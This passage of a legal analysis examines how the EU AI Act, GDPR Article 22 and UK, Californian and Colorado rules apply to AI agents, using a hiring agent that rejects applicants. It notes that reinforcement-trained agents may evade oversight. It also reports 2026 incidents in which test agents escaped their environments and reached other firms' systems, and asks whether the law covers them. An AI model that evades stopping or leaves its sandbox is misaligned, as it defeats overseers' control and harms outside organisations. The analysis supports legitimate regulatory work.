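These measures make the duties possible to meet, though still hard. The duties are hardest to meet for an agent sold for "any office task", because the provider must know what a safe halt means for each tool, and customers may connect tools that the provider has never seen. The provider could allow only connections that it knows how to stop and recover from, and require approval for anything irreversible. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that oversight can be costly and can undermine the main attraction of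 agents, which is that they work on their own. These drawbacks make the duty less appealing, but providers can still meet it.

The stopping mechanism also has to work even if the agent tries to avoid being stopped. Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, will evade oversight. Sending the model a text command to stop is therefore a weaker safeguard than withdrawing the agent's access to email and databases.

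### When approval becomes a formality

This reply largely depends on a person considering what the agent proposes. If the manager approves all 190 rejections by clicking "send all", the applicants are no better off than if the agent had sent the emails on its own.

Approval loses value when the manager has too many cases for the time available, or when refusing would mean redoing hours of work before a deadline. The manager may also see only the agent's summary, which leaves out whatever the agent overlooked. If the agent asks for approval before each of its 30 steps, the manager will probably stop reading well before the step that matters. Requesting approval only for the selection criteria and the doubtful applicants may protect people better than requesting it for every email. This is consistent with Recital 73, under which systems should include mechanisms that help overseers decide "if,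 when and how to intervene".

An authority will struggle to tell real approval from a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective oversight with requirements such as documentation, which an assessor can check against a list or a quality threshold. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing how it was carried out for a particular decision. In its example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the organisation has to show what the clinician saw, including the confidence score and the model version.

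A more direct test would be for the provider to add ten well-qualified fictional applicants to the rejections during a trial and count how many the manager reinstates. If the manager reinstates two, the approval step catches about a fifth of such mistaken rejections, and the provider should not rely on it to make the remaining risk acceptable.

The Act does not clearly require such a result. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning on the screen might satisfy that wording even if nobody reads it, though people must also be able to oversee the system "effectively". For remote biometric identification, by contrast, Article 14(5) generally forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The legislature could have required a person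 to make a real check before an agent rejects a job applicant, but it did not. Data protection law has its own test of human involvement in automated decisions, which may help some applicants.

### What the draft standards cover

The numbering of the standards has changed several times. Nannini and colleagues, working from the drafts of January 2026, describe prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. In March, Serbia's standards institute listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". The prEN 18229-1 draft issued for comment in May covers only logging, and Part 3, prEN 18229-3, now covers only human oversight. DIN published the German edition of that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, still refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old title, so a provider who followed the reference for the oversight rules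 would find a standard on logging.

The oversight draft partly addresses the criticism that Article 14 ignores speed. The table of contents published by DIN lists clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, and separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on moving to a safe state. This structure counts against the argument that an overseer who can disregard an output needs no other power.

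The logging draft requires the provider to ask whether the harm from any identified hazardous situation is irreversible and, if so, to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This would help a rejected applicant prove what happened, but it would not stop the email from being sent.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, sets out a hierarchy of risk controls and a process for deciding which risks are acceptable. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider must consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying the characteristics that create risk. The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider could therefore decide that a person must approve every rejection, while another decides that reviewing a sample after the emails have gone out is enough.

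## Automated decision: finding the decision in a chain of actions

Approval that is only a formality also causes trouble in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR has its own test of whether a person took part in a decision. It mainly binds the employer, as the "controller" that decides why and how to use the applicants' data. It applies however the AI Act classifies the agent, and it is already in force, so the warehouse applicants don't have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The table gives Article 22(1) in full, as it appears in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

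| Wording, in order | The office agent |
|---|---|
| "The data subject shall have the right not to be subject to" | Each of the 200 applicants has this right. |
| "a decision" | The GDPR does not define the word, and the agent takes dozens of steps. |
| "based solely on automated processing, including profiling," | The manager wrote one instruction and may have approved a plan. |
| "which produces legal effects concerning him or her" | A rejection seldom changes anyone's legal rights. |
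| "or similarly significantly affects him or her" | Losing the chance of a job does. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. |

Article 22(2) permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer would struggle to use these exceptions for the warehouse job. Someone who wants the job can hardly feel free to refuse consent. Europe's data protection authorities accepted in joint 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but this employer has only 200.

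The rule on automated decisions goes back to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered automated evaluations of traits such as creditworthiness and performance at work. It fits a simple sequence in which a computer produces a score and somebody then grants or refuses something.

### When a score is the decision

Even that simple sequence led to a dispute about which step was the decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights, and argued that only the lender made decisions.

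The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's view, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't have one, and not from SCHUFA, which did. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's note, adds that the Court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without the applicant having to object.

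Whether a score counts as a decision depends on what other people do with it, so the same score could be a decision at one lender and only information at another. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court sent the case back to Germany partly to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of credit.

Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read the SCHUFA ruling as covering preparatory acts. SCHUFA performed one such act, but an agent may perform thirty, each based on the one before.

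### Which of the agent's steps decides

Suppose the office agent drops 80 of the 200 applicants because they have no forklift licence. It ranks the other 120, books interviews with the top ten, and sends 190 rejections.

The most detailed account of what counts as a decision comes from the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a decision as a conclusion "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Under this guidance, software that only applies a simple rule set by a person does not make a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The guidance isn't binding in the EU, but it is useful for sorting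 the agent's steps.

| Step | Is it a decision about a person? | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for candidates | Choosing a job site is not. Passing over someone in a folder of old applications may be. | Possibly, though the person will probably never know. |
| Filtering out 80 people | Not if the manager set the rule and applicants ticked a box. Yes if the agent chose the requirement or had to judge the CVs. | Yes, because they are out of the running. |
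| Ranking 120 people | Yes, because the agent evaluates each of them. | Yes, if the rejections follow the ranking. |
| Writing the rejections | Not a separate one, unless the agent reconsiders the case. | The email delivers the effect of the earlier steps. |
| Booking interviews | Yes in the ICO's broad sense, if the agent weighs up who gets which time. | Usually not. |

Which step counts as the decision matters mainly when the employer has a person take part in one of the steps. Suppose the manager reads every rejection email to check its tone and then sends it. A person was involved in the decision if the decision is the email, but not if it is the ranking, which the agent had finished before the manager took part.

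The SCHUFA ruling favours treating the ranking as the decision, because the emails draw strongly on it. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the last and least important step. The case is different if a manager rereads the applications and is prepared to reorder the list, because the outcome then depends on the manager's own assessment.

This reasoning doesn't extend to everything that influences who gets the job, such as the choice of job site or the agent's choice of criteria. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), one of the three conditions in the ruling is that the decision concerns an individual. A preference for short commutes doesn't concern any individual until the agent applies it to one. Choosing the criteria is therefore not a decision under Article 22, although it may be the agent's most important choice for the applicants.

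If the office agent hands the ranking to another firm's agent, the other firm may be in SCHUFA's position. But SCHUFA used its own data and method for its own business. A supplier that handles data only on the employer's instructions is normally a "processor", and the employer stays responsible for the decision. If the office agent found the other agent in a directory halfway through the task, the firm running it may not fit either description well. The ICO's report on agentic AI lists the allocation of these roles along the supply chain among the new risks.

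### A manager who approves only the plan

The manager may have approved a plan that read "rank by suitability, interview ten, reject the rest" without looking at any of the 190 people it would exclude. The employer could argue that the rejections are not "solely" automated, because a person chose the method and authorised the result.

That argument fails under the ICO's draft. For every decision about a person, the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have authority to change it, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count as review because it happens long before anyone applies, and approving a plan is closer to designing a system than to reviewing a case. Spot checks don't count either, because some people never receive one.

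A narrow exception applies to plans that contain a real rule. If the manager wrote "reject anyone who ticks 'no licence'", the manager made that decision and the agent only applied it. An instruction to "rank by suitability" leaves the judgement to the agent. Many instructions fall in between. For example, an agent told to require a licence may still have to decide whether a foreign certificate is equivalent.

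Agents also revise their plans. After the manager approves the plan, the agent may find that too many people qualify and start favouring those who live nearby. The manager never approved that criterion, so even a generous view of what plan approval covers wouldn't include it.

Many employers probably already make solely automated decisions with tools much simpler than agents. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* gives automatic rejection based on a "fit" score as an example. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, found that many of them were likely relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the report can't establish how common the practice is. The ICO also requires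 employers that use human review to apply it consistently to every candidate within a hiring stage.

The ICO's approach conflicts with some sensible ways of supervising agents. If the manager checks only the selection criteria and 30 doubtful applicants, the other 160 rejections are still solely automated. In the EU, where none of the exceptions is likely to apply, the employer would have to give each of those rejections a real review too. Six hours of checks is a heavy burden for a customer who bought an agent to save time, but recruiters did this work before they had agents.

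### Explaining criteria the agent chose along the way

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller that makes solely automated decisions to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects the data. An employer can do this with a CV classifier, because the method exists before anyone applies, but the office agent may not have chosen any criteria by the time the employer is collecting applications.

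If "logic" meant a complete list of criteria, an employer could not disclose it in advance when the agent chooses the criteria later. The term more plausibly includes the procedure, so the employer could say that an agent will derive criteria from the job description, rank the applications and reject all but ten. A better solution is to make the agent fix its criteria before it opens the first application. The employer can then publish them, although the agent will be less able to adapt.

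A rejected applicant can ask for more information under Article 15. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient, but handing over a formula is not.

UK law imposes a similar duty after a solely automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, calls for an explanation specific to the person, not a repeat of the privacy notice. The explanation should include the factors that contributed to the decision, whether the system profiled the person, and whether another controller's data influenced the outcome. The ICO also recommends that the system keep an audit trail of key decision points, and expects the organisation to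 understand why the system chose one alternative over another.

If the office agent began to favour short commutes after reading 60 applications, it may have given different scores to two people with identical CVs because it read one before the change and the other after. No single list of criteria would accurately explain both scores. The employer needs to keep a record of which criteria applied to each person, or have the agent rescore everyone whenever the criteria change.

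Without such records, the employer might ask the agent afterwards why it ranked someone 43rd. The model would give a plausible answer, but not necessarily the true one. The employer would learn more by running the application twenty times unchanged and twenty times with the commute cut from an hour to ten minutes. If the average place improves from 43rd to 9th, the commute mattered. The result explains the original rejection only if the employer saved the model version, memory and tools from that day, along with the other applications.

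An employer that prepared for the duty to explain can therefore meet it, though with difficulty. One that kept no records may find it impossible, but only because it chose not to keep them. If a human really reviews the decision, the GDPR's special duty to explain automated decisions no longer applies, because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It gives a right to an explanation of significant adverse decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and it does not require those decisions to be solely automated.

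### Nominal review and trivial actions under other laws

Read literally, the word "solely" lets employers avoid the rules on automated decisions, because one click by a manager means the decision was not based solely on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* allows the same reading, since it describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". The European authorities' joint guidelines reject the literal reading. They require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and say a token gesture is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but the SCHUFA ruling supports them, because the Court found that an automated step could be the decision even though somebody else acted on it afterwards.

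The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a stricter test. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A manager's click on "send all" would not count as meaningful involvement.

The same act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A "send all" button provides that opportunity, so a decision sent this way is not entirely automated even if nobody reads what is above the button.

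The UK's stricter definition comes with milder consequences. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British employer can usually let the office agent reject people without review if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. While the bill was in Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the change would remove an existing right for all decisions except those that use specially protected data, such as health data.

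Under that exception, a significant decision based even partly on such data still can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents or another narrow condition applies. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that agents may infer sensitive information in unexpected ways while pursuing an open-ended goal. If the office agent comes across signs of illness online and takes them into account, an otherwise lawful automated rejection can become unlawful without the employer noticing.

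California's privacy regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, so clicking "send all" does not count. The regulator removed wording from an earlier draft that also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. The office agent would therefore probably fall outside the Californian rules if a trained manager studied the ranking, even if the manager nearly always followed it. In the EU, the ranking might still be a decision under SCHUFA.

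Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, originally covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, which included output that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. Human approval did not exempt a system, but the wording could also cover an agent that only summarised CVs for a manager who made every decision personally. The legislature has since amended the act, so the original text is more useful as a drafting model than as a guide to current Colorado law.

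| Wording | A manager clicks "send all" | Small actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated | Escapes on a literal reading, but not on the authorities' reading | Mostly outside, because the effect must be significant |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Does not escape | Mostly outside, for the same reason |
| UK intelligence services: no "opportunity" for a person to intervene | Escapes | Mostly outside |
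| California: replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Does not escape | Interview times are outside, but allocating shifts to staff is covered |
| Colorado, as enacted in 2024: "substantial factor" | Does not escape | A CV summary could be covered |

Most trivial actions fall outside these laws because they lack the required effect on the person. The word "decision" alone excludes very little. Under the ICO's broad definition, an agent could make hundreds of decisions in an afternoon, such as which email to answer first. The ICO gives a video service's choice of what to recommend as an example of a decision unlikely to be significant.

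The significant-effect threshold is less reliable for agents than for recommendation software because the same action can matter to one person and not to another. A seven o'clock interview is a nuisance for most applicants, but it may exclude a single parent. If an organisation cannot confidently tell whom a decision will significantly affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to every such decision. An employer that did this for every choice of interview time would send many unwanted explanations. Letting applicants choose their own times would avoid the problem.

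### Guidance on agents and the proposed change to Article 22

In its report on agentic AI, the ICO predicts that agents will lead to more automated decisions and stresses that a system's design affects how the law applies to it. The ICO also doubts whether organisations can monitor growing numbers of agents, and suggests they may rely on supervisor agents instead. Supervisor agents could help to find mistakes, but their approval is not human involvement.

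In October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence. One of its 30 requests concerns how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO evidently doesn't regard that problem as solved. It has been firmer about who is responsible. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

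None of the ICO's new guidance on automated decisions is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft in May, and the text is meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026), but the ICO still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. The 2025 act also lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so they could settle whether approving an agent's plan is enough.

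The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The change seems not to have become law, as *Automated individual decision-making*, an unofficial legal reference page, gives the original wording as the text in force. The proposal would keep the three exceptions but specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. An employer could then argue that its agent's rejections were necessary even though the manager had six hours to spare, and the dispute would be about whether the automated decisions were "necessary" rather than whether they were "solely" automated.

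## Placing on the market: agents that act on the outside world before release

Most of the duties discussed so far begin when a company sells an agent or puts it to use. EU product law starts at that point because an unfinished product in a laboratory normally harms nobody outside it. If a prototype washing machine floods the test room, the manufacturer pays for the damage and workplace safety law protects the engineers. A CV classifier under test is even safer because it only gives labels to a tester. But an agent can affect outsiders as soon as its developer gives it working tools, which may be months before customers can buy it.

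The table applies the AI Act's terms to a new, unreleased version of the office agent. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) database of AI laws includes the exclusions.

| Term | Wording | The unreleased version |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) | "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose AI model "on the Union market" | This happens once, when the first customer can get it. |
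| Making available on the market, Article 3(10) | supply "for distribution or use on the Union market" | Somebody has to supply the agent to somebody. |
| | "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free | A free trial can count. |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | handing over a system for its first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union" | The provider's own personnel department could be the first user. |
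| Testing in real-world conditions, Article 3(57) | "temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose" | One employer tries it on a vacancy for a month. |
| | "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment" | The applicants and the inbox are real. |
| | "with a view to gathering reliable and robust data" and checking conformity | The provider runs the trial to learn from it. |
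| Scientific research exclusion, Article 2(6) | systems and models, "including their output", that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | This does not apply, because the provider means to sell the agent. |
| Pre-market exclusion, Article 2(8) | "any research, testing or development activity" before market placement or service | This covers tests on invented applicants. |

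Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons for both exclusions. The legislature wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science, and avoid regulating product development until there was a product. However, the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 60 sets separate rules for such tests of high-risk systems. The provider needs a test plan approved by an authority and, in general, the consent of the people involved, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An employer's trial of the office agent on 200 real applicants would therefore need a plan and consent, but a simulation with 200 invented applicants would not. The European Union's Digital Omnibus extended these rules, which originally covered the uses in Annex III, to products under Annex I as well.

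### Whether the exclusion covers the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing internally had left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said its models had reached the systems of three other organisations during testing.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI considered the unreleased model chiefly responsible and described it as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

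Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) applies, and the duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of models already on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this view, because it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before market placement. An agent also cannot place itself on the market by escaping, because market placement requires someone to supply it commercially, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

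The other exclusion, for scientific research, is a weaker defence because a company that tests a model before deciding whether to sell it also has a commercial purpose. OpenAI would have to show that it developed the unreleased model only for research. If it could, the words "including their output" might also exempt much of what the model did.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute takes the opposite view. He told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is an argument from purpose: the legislature exempted tests because they normally stay in the laboratory, so the reason for the exemption disappears when one does not. But whether Article 2(8) applies depends on what the company was doing and when, and the article does not mention effects on outsiders.

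A better argument concerns the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only testing "prior to" market placement, so it does not cover later tests of a released model. This argument works only if Sol was already on the EU market when the incident happened, and it does not apply directly to the unreleased model.

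The law may still apply indirectly, since Pistillo notes that the duties on the most powerful models cover a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. If OpenAI later released the research model, it would have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks from the start, but that duty may never arise if the model is never released. A company that finds a model too dangerous to sell could end up with fewer duties for it than for a model it considers safe. Küsters calls the gap structural, because the most demanding tests of what a model can do take place before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

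### Whether an unintended exit is a real-world test

If the agents' exit counted as testing in real-world conditions, Article 2(8) would no longer exempt it. The exit fits the location part of the definition, because another company's server is outside the laboratory, but it fits the rest badly. In a real-world test, the tester chooses real conditions in order to gather data and check conformity. The companies were gathering data inside the test environment and had no plan to gather any at Hugging Face.

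Suppose the office agent's provider tests the new version on copies of 200 old applications. The provider mistakenly lets the test account send real email, and 190 people receive a rejection for a job they applied for a year ago. They are as badly off as they would have been in a deliberate trial. But an authority could call this a real-world test only by ignoring the words "with a view to", because the provider was running a simulation that failed.

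Article 2(8) could be read as concerning the conditions of a test rather than the provider's intentions. On that reading, a provider that leaves a working connection to the outside has tested its agent in real conditions. This is reasonable where the provider knew about the connection and accepted the risk, but less convincing where it believed the environment was closed. Article 60 would also make little sense if the agent left the environment unexpectedly, since the provider can't submit a plan for something it doesn't foresee or ask consent from people it doesn't know it will affect. The provider could still avoid breaching Article 60 by cutting every outside connection, though this makes the test less realistic.

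Even if an evaluation counts as testing in real-world conditions, the last sentence of Article 2(8) only removes an exemption. An authority would still have to find a duty that the company breached, and most of the Act's duties depend on a system being placed on the market or put into service. Article 60 sets rules for real-world testing, but they concern high-risk systems, and a model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation usually is not one.

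### Whether it is a serious incident

The term "serious incident" suits an unintended exit much better. Under Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it means an incident or malfunction that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
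- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can count even if nobody intended it or was using the system. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems also accepts an indirect link to the harm, such as a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a later clinical decision. An incident should therefore still count when many steps separate an agent's task from the damage.

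Harm is harder to establish, because an agent that enters another company's systems may not cause any of the four kinds. A website that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure, and it is unclear whether copying data seriously harms "property". Copying personal data might breach fundamental rights law. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which The Next Web gives as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web also notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but nobody can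 show any harm.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. The report alone does not prove that the Act required it, because a cautious company might file one voluntarily.

Later cases show that the threshold is uncertain. In September, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm outside researchers' more serious allegations. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third case, involving a German-language website. The Next Web says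 the Commission confirmed a report, while Euractiv says there was none. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

### The Commission's response

In September 2026, the Commission told MLex that using a model internally, including in tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He added that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover agents that break out of a test.

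On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen later also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

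On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU. As of 6 December, its spokesperson had confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

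Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is more promising than treating an exit as placement on the market, because both companies already have duties for the models they sell. The Commission would still have to show that those duties extend to tests of a model that was never for sale. If it succeeds, it can fine the company up to 3% of yearly sales. An order to withdraw the model, another familiar remedy in product law, would be pointless if the model was never on the market.

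### Unreleased agents at work inside the company

A company can also finish testing an agent and put it to work without selling it. Pistillo calls this internal deployment and mentions that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Article 2(8) is less help to the company here, because its employees are no longer just testing the agent but relying on its work.

For AI systems, the words "for own use in the Union" settle the clearest cases. If the office agent's provider uses the unreleased version to fill a vacancy at its Dublin office, it has put the system into service. It is then both provider and deployer of a recruitment system, and the applicants should get the same protection as if the system were on sale.

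The Act is harder to apply to an American laboratory that uses an unreleased coding agent. If only employees in California use it, there is no "own use in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the laboratory shares the agent's output with employees in Europe, since Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. That provision would not help the victim of an intrusion, who hardly "uses" the agent's output. Even if the Act applies, a coding agent is not normally high-risk, so the rules on AI systems require little of its provider.

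The rules on general-purpose models are more demanding, and they depend only on whether a model is placed on the market. Pistillo argues that a company may place a model on the market by using it in its own business, because "commercial activity" need not mean a sale. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing use for "internal processes" as an example. Pistillo concedes that it strains the natural meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

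Under Recital 97 in the preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this test, a company that screens applicants with an unreleased model has duties, but one that uses the model only to summarise its own meetings does not. The answer is less clear for a model that writes code for the company's next product, because customers could reasonably call that work essential.

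Pistillo argues that the Act begins to apply at internal deployment, unless the company developed and deployed the system specifically and solely for scientific research. An agent that both does research and drafts contracts would not qualify for this exemption. But an agent built only to design and train better AI models might, even though Pistillo singles out this internal use as potentially concerning. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids the question by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models.

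## Ways to repair the definitions: guidance, standards and new legislation

California's lawmakers dealt with unreleased models by writing "internal use" into the statute. The EU could amend the AI Act similarly, but it also has quicker options. The Commission can explain an unclear word in guidelines, and the European standards bodies can spell out a technical duty. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. But most of the definitions can change only through new legislation.

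### What each instrument can change

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Legal effect | Defect it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding | A word with two reasonable readings | Whether one typed instruction "modifies" an agent's purpose |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC write it and the Commission approves it | A presumption of conformity | A duty without a method or a figure | How to measure accuracy over whole tasks |
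| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding | A harmful use missing from Annex III | An agent that chooses tenants |
| Amending law | Parliament and the Council | Binding | Wording that depends on the wrong fact | A purpose that comes from the agent's own plan |

The wording of Article 25 leaves open whether an employer can "modify the intended purpose" of an agent with one instruction or only through a lasting change in how it uses the agent. Guidelines suit this problem well, because companies mostly need to know which reading the authorities will apply. But a court can reject the Commission's reading, so a provider that relied on it has no guaranteed defence. The risk grows as guidelines move further from the text. If a court accepted BSA's objection to paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, many general agents would leave the high-risk category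 at once, and the people they affect would lose the protection that came with it.

Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to add a use to Annex III if the systems are intended for one of the eight areas already listed and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission must consider, among other things, how far a system acts autonomously and how easily people can correct or reverse its results, and these criteria seem well suited to agents. For example, Annex III does not mention choosing tenants, but the Commission could arguably add it under the heading of essential private services.

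A delegated act would do little about the office agent. The Commission cannot add "agents that send emails without approval" to the high-risk list, because Article 7 requires an intended use in a listed area. Its power to extend the list therefore depends on "intended purpose", the same term that keeps a general agent off the list. Article 6 also lets the Commission adjust the conditions for the minor-task exemption. With evidence that agents that only book interviews are safe, it could add a condition for them, which would settle the doubt that paragraph 90 of its draft guidelines creates.

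Legislation can change anything in the Act, and it can be quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. But it mainly postponed duties that companies were not ready for, with a deadline only days away. A contested change to a definition would probably take longer; the original Act took more than three years.

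Such a change could still be short. Article 3(12) covers only what the provider says about its system. The legislature could add uses that the provider "knows or should know" its customers make of it. The words "should know" would cover a provider that ignores evidence of those uses in its support tickets. A provider whose customers use its system to screen job applicants every day could no longer rely on a website statement that excludes hiring. It would also have to monitor how customers use the system, which some customers would dislike.

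### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. A committee of experts writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments on it in a stage called the enquiry. After a vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law.

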